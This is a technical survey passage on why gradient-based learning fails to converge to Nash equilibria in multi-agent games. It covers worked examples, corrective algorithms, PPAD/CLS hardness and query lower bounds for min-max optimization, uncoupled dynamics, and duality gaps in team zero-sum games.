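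In the circling game, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, because when one parameter is zero the other agent's loss is zero whatever it does. A step takes x to x − hy and y to y + hx. The new squared distance from the origin is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the agents complete a turn in about 63 steps and end it 37% further out. With h = 0.01, they end each turn about 3% further out, so smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it.

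The saddle game also has a Nash equilibrium at the origin. If y is 0, agent 1's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and the same holds for agent 2 when x is 0. Each step multiplies the sum x + y by 1 − 3h and the difference x − y by 1 + h. The sum shrinks to zero but the difference grows, so the agents reach the origin only if x and y start exactly equal. With h = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 grows past 1 in 49 steps.

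Both agents in this game benefit from leaving the origin, since each has a loss of 0 there and −1.5 at x = 1 and y = −1. At the origin, they are like the two pursuers who both chase the prey from behind.

In the trap game, the eigenvalues have positive real parts, so gradient play converges to the origin for any step size below 1/7. But the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. When y is 0, agent 1's loss is −x²/4, which is highest at x = 0, so agent 1 could lower its loss by moving in either direction. Agent 1 stays there because agent 2 reacts. If agent 1 moves to a positive x, agent 2 moves toward its best response, y = 2x, where agent 1's gradient is 3.5x, so gradient descent moves x back toward 0.

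The trap game has no Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 can always lower its loss by making x larger. A designer who watches only the parameters or the gradients would see clean convergence. Computing the Nash gap would reveal the problem, since agent 1's possible gain from changing x alone is unlimited.

### Which games allow which failure

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, worked out how common these failures are across classes of game. They consider equilibria where each agent's own loss curves strictly upward. The diagonal of J is then positive, so the eigenvalues have a positive sum and at least one direction attracts. Another direction can still repel, as in the saddle game. They prove that if the losses are twice continuously differentiable, the size of J never exceeds some L, and every step size is below 1/L, then the starting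 points from which learning reaches an equilibrium with a repelling direction have total volume zero. Agents that start at random therefore miss the equilibrium with probability 1, even if they start in a tiny ball around it.

The result also holds if agents estimate their gradients from samples, as they do in reinforcement learning, as long as the estimates are unbiased, the noise pushes in every direction, and the step sizes shrink on a standard schedule.

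| Class of game | Does every strict Nash equilibrium attract nearby learners? | Is every attracting fixed point a local Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | No | Yes |
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| General-sum | No | No |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents' effects on each other's gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel in S and leave only each agent's own curvature. These curvatures are positive at a strict equilibrium, which makes the point attracting. The guarantee doesn't apply to the circling game because its curvatures are zero. In a potential game, J is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues also has a positive diagonal, so a trap is impossible. Mixed games lack both kinds of structure, so they can have strict equilibria that don't attract as well as traps.

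General-sum games can also produce motion that never settles. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos, is the gradient dynamics of a three-player game. Gradient play can reproduce almost any smooth motion, because we can assign one player to each coordinate and choose that player's loss so that its derivative gives the coordinate's required speed.

### Linear-quadratic games

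The small games above have no states or policies, so they leave open whether policy gradient fails in the same way when agents control something over time. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, tested this on one of the simplest such problems. The state z is a vector that evolves as

z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t),

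where uᵢ is agent i's action (this A describes the environment and is unrelated to the antisymmetric part of J). Each agent uses a linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢz and adjusts the entries of Kᵢ to reduce its own total cost, zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ summed over time. The matrices Qᵢ and Rᵢ set how much the agent dislikes deviations of the state from zero and how much it dislikes effort.

In linear quadratic problems with one agent, policy gradient is guaranteed to converge globally. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) extends the guarantee to two opposed agents, using methods in which one player leads and the other follows, and these converge globally to the Nash equilibrium. For the general-sum version, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if the initial state varies in every direction, every fixed point among policies that keep the system stable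 is a Nash equilibrium. The only remaining question is whether agents that start near an equilibrium converge to it.

They sampled games with two agents and a two-dimensional state, so each agent had two parameters to learn. For each setting of the costs, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed a Nash equilibrium of each game with a standard numerical method and checked the eigenvalues of J at that equilibrium. In the main setting, agent 1's actions affect both coordinates of the state, but its cost depends mostly on the second. Agent 2's actions directly affect only the second coordinate, but its cost depends more on the first.

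Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the sampled games had an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids. The share was at least 5% for every cost setting tested in the main arrangement. The lower end is uncertain because the paper also reports finding no such games in a separate run whose settings overlap with that arrangement. The upper figure applies to small random systems and doesn't estimate how often the failure occurs in applications, but it shows that the failure can occur in games that weren't specially constructed to produce it.

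In two of these games, Mazumdar and colleagues started both agents within 0.25 of the equilibrium and ran policy gradient with a step size of 0.05. The agents moved away and settled into a cycle, and different starts led to the same cycle. Averaging the policies over time did not recover the equilibrium, although it would in matching pennies. The researchers argue that overly large steps do not cause such cycles, because the equilibrium repels learners at any step size. They expect more complex games and policies to behave no better, but they did not test any.

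### Corrections to the gradient

Researchers have proposed several changes to the update rule. The table gives the direction each method follows instead of the gradients ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y), and the method's effect in the circling game with h = 0.1.

| Method | Direction | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient play | ξ | × 1.005 |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment, λ = 1 | ξ + λAᵀξ | × 0.906 |
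| Optimism | twice the current ξ, minus the previous ξ | × 0.995 |
| Extra-gradient | ξ at the point that a plain step would reach | × 0.995 |
| Two learning rates | ξ, with agent 2's steps ten times larger | × 1.049 |

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which adds the term Aᵀξ. In the circling game, this term equals (x, y), so it pulls the agents straight toward the origin. An earlier method, consensus optimization, adds Jᵀξ instead. That term shrinks the gradients even when doing so raises the losses, so it can draw the agents to a point where they all have their highest possible loss. Symplectic gradient adjustment leaves S out of the extra term, so it does not change gradient play in a potential game.

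The adjustment helps most when attraction to the equilibrium is weak and rotation around it is strong. With losses x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy, plain gradient play converges only for step sizes below about 0.02. In Balduzzi and colleagues' experiment, it converged very slowly at 0.01 and diverged at 0.032, while the adjusted method converged at both.

Letcher and colleagues prove that the adjusted method converges locally to stable fixed points, meaning fixed points where J is invertible and S has no negative eigenvalues, if the weight λ is between 0 and 4/κ and the step size h is small enough. Here κ is the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. They also prove that, with small λ and h, the method almost surely avoids points where J has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. Neither result guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium. They show by example that a stable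 fixed point need not be a local Nash equilibrium, and that a Nash equilibrium need not be stable.

In the saddle game, A is zero, so the adjustment does nothing and the agents still leave the equilibrium. In the trap game, an adjustment with λ = 0.1 raises the real part of the eigenvalues from 0.25 to 0.65, which pulls the agents in more strongly. The agents also need derivatives of each other's losses, and following the adjusted direction can raise an agent's own loss. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this because they want a stable fixed point, for example when training two networks against each other to produce images, but a self-interested agent would have no reason to accept it.

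Optimism and extra-gradient need only gradients. Optimism uses the latest change in the gradient to predict the next one, while extra-gradient takes a trial step and updates with the gradient at that point. Balduzzi and colleagues report that optimism approximately converges in two-player zero-sum games whose losses are linear in each player's parameters, like the circling game. In more general settings, it converges to coarse correlated equilibria. In the circling game, each extra-gradient step of size h multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴, so the method converges for any h below 1.

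Both methods change the update by an amount proportional to h². With small steps, this changes the outcome only if the real part of an eigenvalue is zero or close to it, as in the circling game. Otherwise the agents behave much as they would under plain gradient play, still leaving the equilibrium of the saddle game and still settling in the trap game. With h = 0.1, extra-gradient closes 4% of the remaining distance to the trap at each step, whereas plain gradient play closes less than 1%.

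Giving the two agents different learning rates does not help in the circling game, but in other zero-sum games it can stop them from converging to a bad point. Suppose agent 1 chooses x to minimise f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, and agent 2 chooses y to maximise it. With equal rates and small steps, the agents converge to the origin, although with x = 0, agent 2's choice of y = 0 minimises f instead of maximising it. If agent 2 learns more than twice as fast as agent 1, they move away from the origin.

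Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved a general version of this for two-player zero-sum games. Let τ be the maximiser's learning rate divided by the minimiser's. A sufficiently regular fixed point is stable for every τ above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minmax equilibrium. At such a point, the maximiser cannot gain by a small move, and the minimiser cannot gain by one once the maximiser has responded. Other fixed points become unstable when τ is large enough. The threshold differs from point to point, and Fiez and Ratliff's formulas for it require knowing the fixed point first.

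This kind of equilibrium is weaker than Nash because it assumes that one agent anticipates the other's reply. By an analogous standard, the origin of the trap game is acceptable. If agent 2 always responds with y = 2x, agent 1's loss becomes 3.75x², which is lowest at 0. Whether the trap counts as a failure therefore depends on whether agent 1 should anticipate that reply. The outcome also depends on how fast each agent learns, since the agents move away from the origin if agent 1 learns more than twice as fast as agent 2.

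These convergence guarantees are either local, meaning they hold only if learning starts close enough to the right point, or limited to a narrow class of games. The guarantee for two learning rates covers two opposed players, and optimism and extra-gradient can also fail when the opponents are teams.

### No algorithm converges in every well-behaved game

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no correction can supply a global guarantee for general games. The theorem covers any algorithm that computes the next parameters from the earlier ones. It shows that three requirements conflict:

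- The algorithm stops only at fixed points, where every agent's own gradient is zero.
- It avoids strict maxima, which are fixed points where uᵀJu is negative for every nonzero vector u. Every agent is then at a maximum of its own loss. For any such point and any bounded region of starts, some choice of the algorithm's settings must make the starts that lead there a set of volume zero.
- From any start, and with suitable settings, the parameters stay bounded and converge in every game that is coercive, analytic and nondegenerate. In a coercive game, every agent's loss goes to infinity as the parameters do. In an analytic game, a power series describes each loss around every point. In a nondegenerate game, J is invertible at every fixed point.

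Letcher's counterexample has two players:

ℓ₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g

ℓ₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g

where g = ¼ [y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]. Each player has private terms in its own parameter, and in the remaining terms one player's loss is the other's gain. The game satisfies all three conditions in the last requirement, but its only fixed point is the origin, which is a strict maximum. An algorithm therefore has to send the losses to infinity, settle at the worst point, stop where some agent still has a nonzero gradient, or move forever within a bounded region. One loss alone cannot create this problem, because a coercive loss always has a lowest point. Here each player has a best choice against any fixed choice by the other, but no pair of choices is best for both at once.

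Algorithms can still fail to converge even when a game has a good fixed point. For any algorithm that meets the first two requirements, any bounded continuous distribution of starting points, and any ε above zero, Letcher constructs a similar game whose only fixed point is a strict minimum. The algorithm cycles or diverges with probability at least 1 − ε, because Letcher can make the region that leads to the minimum arbitrarily small.

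The corrections can fail even when the players are fully opposed. Letcher gives a zero-sum game in which symplectic gradient adjustment, optimism, extra-gradient and several other methods almost surely stay bounded without converging, if their step sizes are small enough. In 1,000 runs on the general-sum game above with a step size of 0.01, every tested algorithm cycled each time. These results imply that no general substitute for a potential function exists, because a continuous quantity that has a lower limit and falls at every step until learning stops would rule out such cycles.

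The counterexample has no Nash equilibrium in its parameters, but a finite Markov game always has one in randomized policies, so the theorem does not directly cover agents that store a table of probabilities. It matters more for agents that use neural networks, because their losses can have almost any shape. Even if a fixed point exists, finding it may be intractable. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-hard when one player descends an objective and the other ascends it. Letcher leaves open whether cycles of this kind arise in the high-dimensional games used in practice to train agents.

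## Is the difficulty in the learning algorithms or in the games themselves?

Letcher's theorem covers learners that adjust their parameters step by step, but dropping learning altogether does not, in general, remove the difficulty. One computer could collect every agent's rewards and compute an equilibrium by any method, but no known method is fast on every game, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. Other theorems, which do not depend on that belief, limit what agents can reach when each knows only its own rewards.

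### A line whose end is hard to find

Complexity theorists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but NP-hardness does not suit the search for a Nash equilibrium, because NP-hard problems typically ask whether a solution exists and every finite game has an equilibrium. In 1994 Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems in which a solution always exists, but the proof of its existence gives no quick way to find it.

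A puzzle called End-of-the-Line defines the class. It has 2ᴺ rooms, each labelled with a string of N bits, and two short programs. Given a room's label, one program returns the label of the next room and the other the label of the previous room. A passage leads from room A to room B only if the first program returns B for A and the second returns A for B. Every room therefore has at most one way in and one way out, so the rooms form separate lines and loops. Room 0 has a next room but no previous one, so it starts a line. The task is to find another room where a line starts or ends.

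Such a room must exist, because the number of rooms is finite and the line from room 0 can never return to a room it has already visited. If it did, that room would have two ways in, or room 0 would have one. Following the line always leads to the end, but the walk may be very long, even if the two programs fit on a page. With N = 100 there are about 10³⁰ rooms, and a computer that visits a billion rooms a second could need 40 trillion years.

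A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast algorithm can translate it into this puzzle. It is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm can translate the puzzle into it, and PPAD-complete if both hold. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in the class, and PPAD would equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that PPAD and P differ, and such a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

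In the smaller class CLS, each room also has a number, and the numbers rise along every line. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) recount in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that CLS contains exactly the problems that are in PPAD and can also be solved by local search, which means repeatedly improving a solution until no neighbouring one is better. The rising numbers alone do not shorten a line, because they can take exponentially many values. But the line is shorter if every step must raise the number by a noticeable amount, which is why minimising a function is often easy.

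### Two players with separate rewards

Work in the 2000s by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and by Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even in a one-shot game with two players. A one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state in which later rewards do not count, so an algorithm that finds Nash equilibria in all Markov games would also have to find them in one-shot games.

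The two-player games in which an equilibrium is hard to find are all mixed. If the players share one reward, the joint action with the largest reward is an equilibrium, and if their rewards sum to zero, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. With three players, even zero-sum games can be hard. Adding a player who has only one action, and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two players' rewards, turns any two-player game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibria. This is one reason why guarantees for competitive games mostly cover only two players.

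Small games remain easy to solve by enumeration. One can guess which actions each player uses with positive probability, then solve linear equations for the probabilities. Two players with three actions each have 49 combinations to try, but with twenty actions each there are more than 10¹². Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that it is NP-hard to test whether a game has an equilibrium with a given reward, or more than one equilibrium.

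Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes one easier to find only if the approximation is coarse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each player has N actions. Biggar and colleagues recall that the problem stays PPAD-complete when ε shrinks as 1 over a polynomial in the size of the game. If ε stays fixed as the game grows, there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises over a number of actions proportional to log N. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta used this fact to find one by enumeration in time of about N to the power log N, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Rubinstein later showed that this is close to the best possible for some small fixed ε, assuming that End-of-the-Line takes exponential time.

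### Minimising one function and playing two sides against each other

A game between two opposed sides is simpler to describe, because it needs only one function f. One side chooses x to lower f and the other chooses y to raise it. If each side is one player choosing probabilities over its actions, f is linear in x and in y, and the problem is easy. If a side consists of several agents who randomise separately, or of a neural network, f can have any shape. The usual goal is then an approximate stationary point, where neither side can improve its outcome by more than ε to first order by moving alone. This requirement is weak because a side can be at its worst choice there, as in the previous section's example with two learning rates.

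For one player minimising a smooth function f, gradient descent quickly finds a point where the gradient's length is at most ε. Suppose that f lies between 0 and 1 and that its gradient changes by no more than the distance moved. Each step x ← x − ∇f then lowers f by at least half the squared length of the gradient. Until descent reaches such a point, each step lowers f by more than ε²/2, so it gets there within 2/ε² steps. For ε = 0.01 that is at most 20,000 steps, however many variables there are. The point may be a poor local solution, since finding the lowest value of such a function is intractable too.

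This argument uses f itself as the potential function. It fails for gradient descent-ascent because one side raises f while the other lowers it. For several years theorists did not know whether another argument could replace it. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard if a joint constraint on x and y makes one side's allowed choices depend on the other's choice. In most games the players' constraints are independent, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled that case in 2026.

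Hardness proofs for ordinary Nash equilibria often rely on one player imitating the other. They start with a function F whose fixed points are hard to find. One player is rewarded for choosing x close to F(y), and the other for choosing y close to x. In equilibrium x = y = F(x), so any equilibrium gives a fixed point of F. The players need separate rewards because in a min-max game, any reward one player gets for closeness is a loss to the other.

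Bernasconi and Castiglioni start instead from a circuit whose outputs feed back into its inputs. Each node must carry a 0, a 1 or a "garbage" value that satisfies almost any gate, and finding consistent values is PPAD-complete. In their game, both players choose numbers for every node, which counts as 0 if the players' numbers are close and as 1 if they are far apart. The objective pulls the numbers together when a gate's output should be 0, and an extra term is meant to push them apart when it should be 1.

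No smooth term can always do this, because a fixed-point argument shows that at least one point with x = y remains stable. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore choose a term that makes these unwanted points hard to find. Each such point solves a second PPAD-hard problem, a linear variational inequality. This problem asks for a point z in a cube such that no move from z within the cube has a negative inner product with Dz + c, for a given matrix D and vector c. A stationary point of the whole game then either gives a consistent circuit or contains a node that solves the inequality. Both problems encode the same instance of End-of-the-Line, so either outcome solves that instance.

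The numbers at a node also influence the gates that the node feeds, which disturbs the numbers' gradients. To offset this, the construction contains n copies of each node's numbers, each with a different built-in correction. The disturbance grows only as fast as log n, while the corrections cover a range proportional to n, so with enough copies some corrections nearly cancel it.

The proof rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε and in the number of variables d, unless P equals PPAD. It leaves open a method that evaluates f only a few times but computes for a long time between evaluations. In a two-player game with N actions each, 2N² queries reveal every payoff, and the only remaining difficulty is computation. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap a few months later. It replaced parts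 of the circuit with a gate whose rule the algorithm can learn only through queries, and replaced the inequality with a search for a fixed point of a function hidden in the same way. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis had shown in 1989 that finding a fixed point of a hidden function takes exponentially many queries.

The resulting lower bound holds without any assumption about P and PPAD. When 1/ε grows as a suitable polynomial in d, any algorithm that queries values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d. The bound still holds if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries or can also query second or higher derivatives up to any fixed order. It therefore covers extra-gradient and optimistic methods, which use gradients, and symplectic gradient adjustment, which also uses second derivatives. Reinforcement learners have less information than the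 algorithms in the theorem, since they receive only noisy estimates of the gradient.

The table shows how the number of questions depends on the shape of f. A function is convex in x if it curves upward like a bowl, so every local minimum is a global one. It is concave in y if it curves downward.

| Problem | Goal | Questions about f and its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise over x alone, any smooth f | Stationary point | About 1/ε² are enough |
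| Min-max, convex in x and concave in y | Global solution | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) are enough |
| Min-max, any shape in x but concave in y | Stationary point | Polynomial in d and 1/ε are enough |
| Min-max, any shape in both | Stationary point | Exponential in a power of d are necessary |

Even simple objectives can be hard. The same group, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard when the objective is a sum of products of two variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. Linear objectives are easy, so quadratic ones are the simplest that could be hard. The proof first builds a hard cubic objective, then replaces each cubic term with a quadratic expression that uses extra variables and has a derivative close to that of the cubic term. It follows that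 equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in games between two teams of two players, which *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) established independently.

These constructions need many variables. Kalavasis and colleagues studied the smallest case, in which each side controls one number between 0 and 1. A single player with one variable can find a stationary point by bisection, which gains three digits of accuracy for every ten gradient evaluations. With two opposed players, they proved that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case to reach an error of ε, so reducing the error a hundredfold raises this minimum about tenfold. They also proved the problem CLS-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the number of digits unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time.

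The two-variable problem is easy at moderate accuracy, because checking a grid of about 1/ε² points always finds a solution. Minimising a function of two variables is already CLS-hard, so the result does not show that opposition makes a two-variable problem harder. It is not known whether the two-variable problem with opposition is PPAD-hard.

### Learners that know only their own rewards

The computer in these results is given the whole game, whereas independent learners have much less information. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent's updates may depend on its own rewards and on everyone's actions, but not on the other agents' rewards. Independent Q-learning, gradient play and the standard no-regret rules are all uncoupled. Symplectic gradient adjustment is not, and neither is Nash-Q, in which each agent keeps a table of everyone's rewards.

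*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that if an uncoupled learning rule is deterministic and smooth, and depends only on the current policies, it cannot reach the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. The theorem does not depend on whether P equals PPAD, because it concerns what the agents know, not how fast they compute. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) presents the original argument with three players and extends the theorem to games played with quantum states.

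Each player has two actions, A and B. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns aᵢ for playing A against B, 1 for playing B against A, and 0 if the two actions match. Each aᵢ is close to 1 and known only to player i. The players' interests are mixed, since all three earn nothing when they all choose the same action.

Three players in a circle who each choose A or B cannot all differ from their neighbours, so in equilibrium they must randomise. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if A and B give it the same expected reward, which happens when player 2 plays A with probability a₁/(1 + a₁). Player 2's equilibrium policy therefore depends on player 1's reward, which player 2 does not know.

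Suppose a₂ and a₃ are 1, and a₁ is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. In equilibrium, player 2 plays A with probability 0.474, 0.5 or 0.524 respectively, while players 1 and 3 play it with probability 0.5 in all three games. Player 2's own rewards are the same each time, so its update rule is the same too. Since an equilibrium has to be a resting point, this rule must keep player 2 still at all three probabilities when the others are at 0.5. The same holds for every value between them, so player 2 does not react to small changes in its own policy when the others are at 0.5.

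The same reasoning applies to each player, so every diagonal entry is zero in the matrix of derivatives of the update rule at the equilibrium, and the eigenvalues sum to zero. Because the update rule gives the direction of movement, not a gradient to subtract, the equilibrium attracts nearby learners at a steady rate only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. That is impossible when the eigenvalues sum to zero.

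Hart and Mas-Colell got around the theorem in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* by letting agents experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. They showed that such agents can find a deterministic equilibrium with probability 1 whenever the game has one. Under one simple rule, an agent repeats its action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response to the others'. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Play can settle only at an equilibrium, and the agents eventually reach one by chance. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong report that one round of memory is not enough in general, and that similar procedures bring play close to an equilibrium in every finite game, including games that have no deterministic one.

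These rules amount to blind search. With ten agents and two actions each, the chance that random play hits one particular combination twice in a row is about one in a million. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that some of this delay is unavoidable, by giving a lower bound for all uncoupled rules at some fixed accuracy ε. The number of rounds needed is exponential in n for n agents with two actions each, and grows at least as some power of N for two agents with N actions each. Agents who know only their own rewards must pass information about them through their actions, and one round of play carries few bits.

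The bound needs no assumption about P and PPAD, but a game with n agents and two actions each has reward tables of 2ⁿ entries, so a number of rounds exponential in n may be only polynomial in the size of the tables. The rewards in many practical games can be described much more compactly, and the bound does not necessarily apply to those games. The bound also concerns Nash equilibrium, not the coarse correlated equilibria that no-regret learners approach.

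### Dynamics that may use every reward

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that for some games no continuous learning rule converges to the Nash equilibria, even if it uses every player's rewards. Their strict definition of convergence requires every equilibrium to be a resting point, equilibria in one connected set to rank equally, and some quantity to fall along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium.

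*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), a preprint by Milionis and colleagues, uses a game whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. With two players and three actions each, the set of all possible policies is a solid four-dimensional body without holes. A continuous rule that drew the whole body into the loop would in effect shrink a solid onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. So under any continuous rule, some points outside the loop do not flow into it. Milionis and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for approximate equilibria in a set of games of positive measure, so the obstacle is not limited to a few exceptional games.

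Biggar and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that it explains why learning fails. The game for exact equilibria is degenerate, meaning that it depends on numerical coincidences that a tiny change in the rewards destroys. The theorem also depends on its strict definition, which requires more than reaching an equilibrium from every start. A continuous rule can do that in every game by picking one equilibrium and moving every policy straight toward it. Because an exact equilibrium is also an approximate one, the result for approximate equilibria must require more as well.

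This rule would not normally be called learning, because it has to know the equilibrium in advance. Biggar and colleagues prove that, for two-player games, if a fast program could compute the direction in which the rule moves from any given policies, P would equal PPAD. The equilibrium would lie on the line through those policies in that direction, and they show how to find every equilibrium on a line in polynomial time, because a line passes through few of the possible combinations of actions in use. One call to the program would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium.

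They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium in all games: if each step is fast to compute, P equals PPAD. This is much stronger than saying that equilibria are slow to find, because the conjecture covers rules that take exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker version for rules with a potential function that is quick to compute. Such a rule would turn the search for an equilibrium into a local search, which would make PPAD equal CLS. Unless PPAD equals CLS, no convergence proof for general games can use the argument that works for gradient descent, even with a more elaborate quantity in place of f.

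The full conjecture is open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why the usual methods are unlikely to settle it. These methods test a supposed rule by evaluating its direction at chosen points, but they can check only polynomially many. The rule could match a known process at every tested point, which would reveal nothing new, and still lead to an equilibrium from an untested point.

### How far the worst cases reach

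All the hardness results concern the worst game in a class. They rule out an algorithm that is guaranteed to succeed on every game in the class, but an algorithm may still succeed on a particular game or on most of them. The random linear-quadratic games in the previous section are consistent with this, since policy gradient was almost sure to miss the computed equilibrium in only a minority of them.

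The games in the proofs are also very different from the games people train agents on. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction uses at least 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) copies of the numbers at each node and requires an accuracy finer than 10⁻⁴², while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. The proof requires only that these quantities be polynomial in the size of the circuit, and a more careful construction might make them much less extreme.

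The query bound has the same weakness. In the paper's construction, the number of variables grows as the twelfth power of the circuit's size, while the logarithm of the number of questions grows as its cube root, so the exponent in the bound grows roughly as the 36th root of the number of variables. For a trillion variables, that root is about 2, and the bound rules out nothing of practical interest at that size. Bernasconi and colleagues also leave open whether some algorithm needs only d^(1/ε) questions, which would be polynomial in d for every fixed accuracy ε.

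Neither result therefore explains why a particular training run cycles or stalls. They do show that a proof of fast convergence must use some property of the game beyond smooth rewards and a finite number of actions.

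## What changes when cooperating teams compete against each other?

Games between two teams have a lot of structure, since any two players' interests are either fully aligned or fully opposed. If each team could act as a single player, linear programming would find an equilibrium. But teammates often have to act separately and randomize independently. This makes Nash equilibria PPAD-hard to find even with two players on each side, and it makes standard learning methods fail on a game simple enough to solve by hand.

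### Two pursuers without a shared coin

Suppose a prey leaves a canyon by the north or the south exit, and two pursuers catch it only if both are waiting at the exit it takes. A catch is worth 1 to the pursuers and −1 to the prey. If the pursuers can toss a coin together, out of the prey's sight, they can both go north on heads and south on tails. They then catch the prey half the time, whichever exit it takes.

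Without a shared coin, the pursuers choose independently, going north with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the prey goes north, they catch it with probability p₁p₂. If it goes south, they catch it with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The pursuers can therefore guarantee at most a 1/4 chance of a catch, which they achieve by each tossing their own fair coin.

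The team's reward is linear in p₁ and linear in p₂, but it contains the product p₁p₂, so it is not jointly concave in them. If the prey picks an exit at random, the team gets 1/2 when both members always go north or both always go south. The policy halfway between these, in which each member flips a separate coin, gets only 1/4. A single player never has this problem, because any mixture of two best replies is itself a best reply. Guarantees for objectives that are convex in one side's policy and concave in the other's therefore do not carry over to teams.

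Which side commits first now matters too. If the pursuers announce their probabilities first, the prey can limit them to 1/4. If the prey announces first, the pursuers coordinate on the likelier exit and get at least 1/2. The difference between these values, called the duality gap, is positive, so the canyon game has no team Nash equilibrium. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) adds that such an equilibrium exists whenever the gap is zero.

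Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the largest possible gap is exactly 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ) when rewards lie between −1 and 1, each team has k players, and each player has two actions. This is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two and 1.875 for teams of five. With rewards in this range, no gap can exceed 2.

Their example is a team version of matching pennies, in which every player picks heads or tails. If both teams are unanimous, team A wins when they match and team B wins when they differ. If only one team is unanimous, it wins, and if neither is, they tie. A team that has to commit to a strategy first can do no better than to have every player toss a fair coin. If team A does this, team B can play all tails and lose only when all k players on team A also land on tails. Team B's average reward is then 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ, or about 0.998 per game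 with ten players on each team.

To show that no game has a larger gap, Schulman and Vazirani replace the team's shared random signal with independent choices by each player. Suppose two teammates with a shared signal would both play heads 2% of the time and both play tails 98% of the time. If each independently plays heads 2% of the time, they both play heads only 0.04% of the time, a fiftieth of what the plan requires. If each plays heads 10% of the time instead, they both play heads 1% of the time and both play tails 81% of the time, so each part of the plan keeps at least half its probability. For any plan of a team of k players, a similar adjustment keeps at least a share 2¹⁻ᵏ of every joint action's probability.

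The players can also commit in an interleaved order. In team matching pennies, if two members of one team commit before anyone on the other team, the other team can secure an average of at least 1/2, however large the teams are. In other games no single commitment is decisive. Schulman and Vazirani state that some games have a gap that stays large as the teams grow, even though the effect of swapping two neighbours in the order shrinks in inverse proportion to team size.

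### Choosing an equilibrium for a team

The canyon game also has a Nash equilibrium with the worst possible outcome for the team. Both pursuers wait in the north, the prey leaves by the south, and neither pursuer gains by moving alone.

In 1997 von Stengel and Koller proposed the team-maxmin equilibrium for a team facing one opponent. The teammates choose the separate policies that give them the highest guaranteed reward, and the opponent chooses a reply such that no player can gain by changing policy alone. All team-maxmin equilibria of a game have the same value, and no Nash equilibrium gives the team more. A later variant adds a coordination device, which gives the teammates a shared random signal that the opponent can't see.

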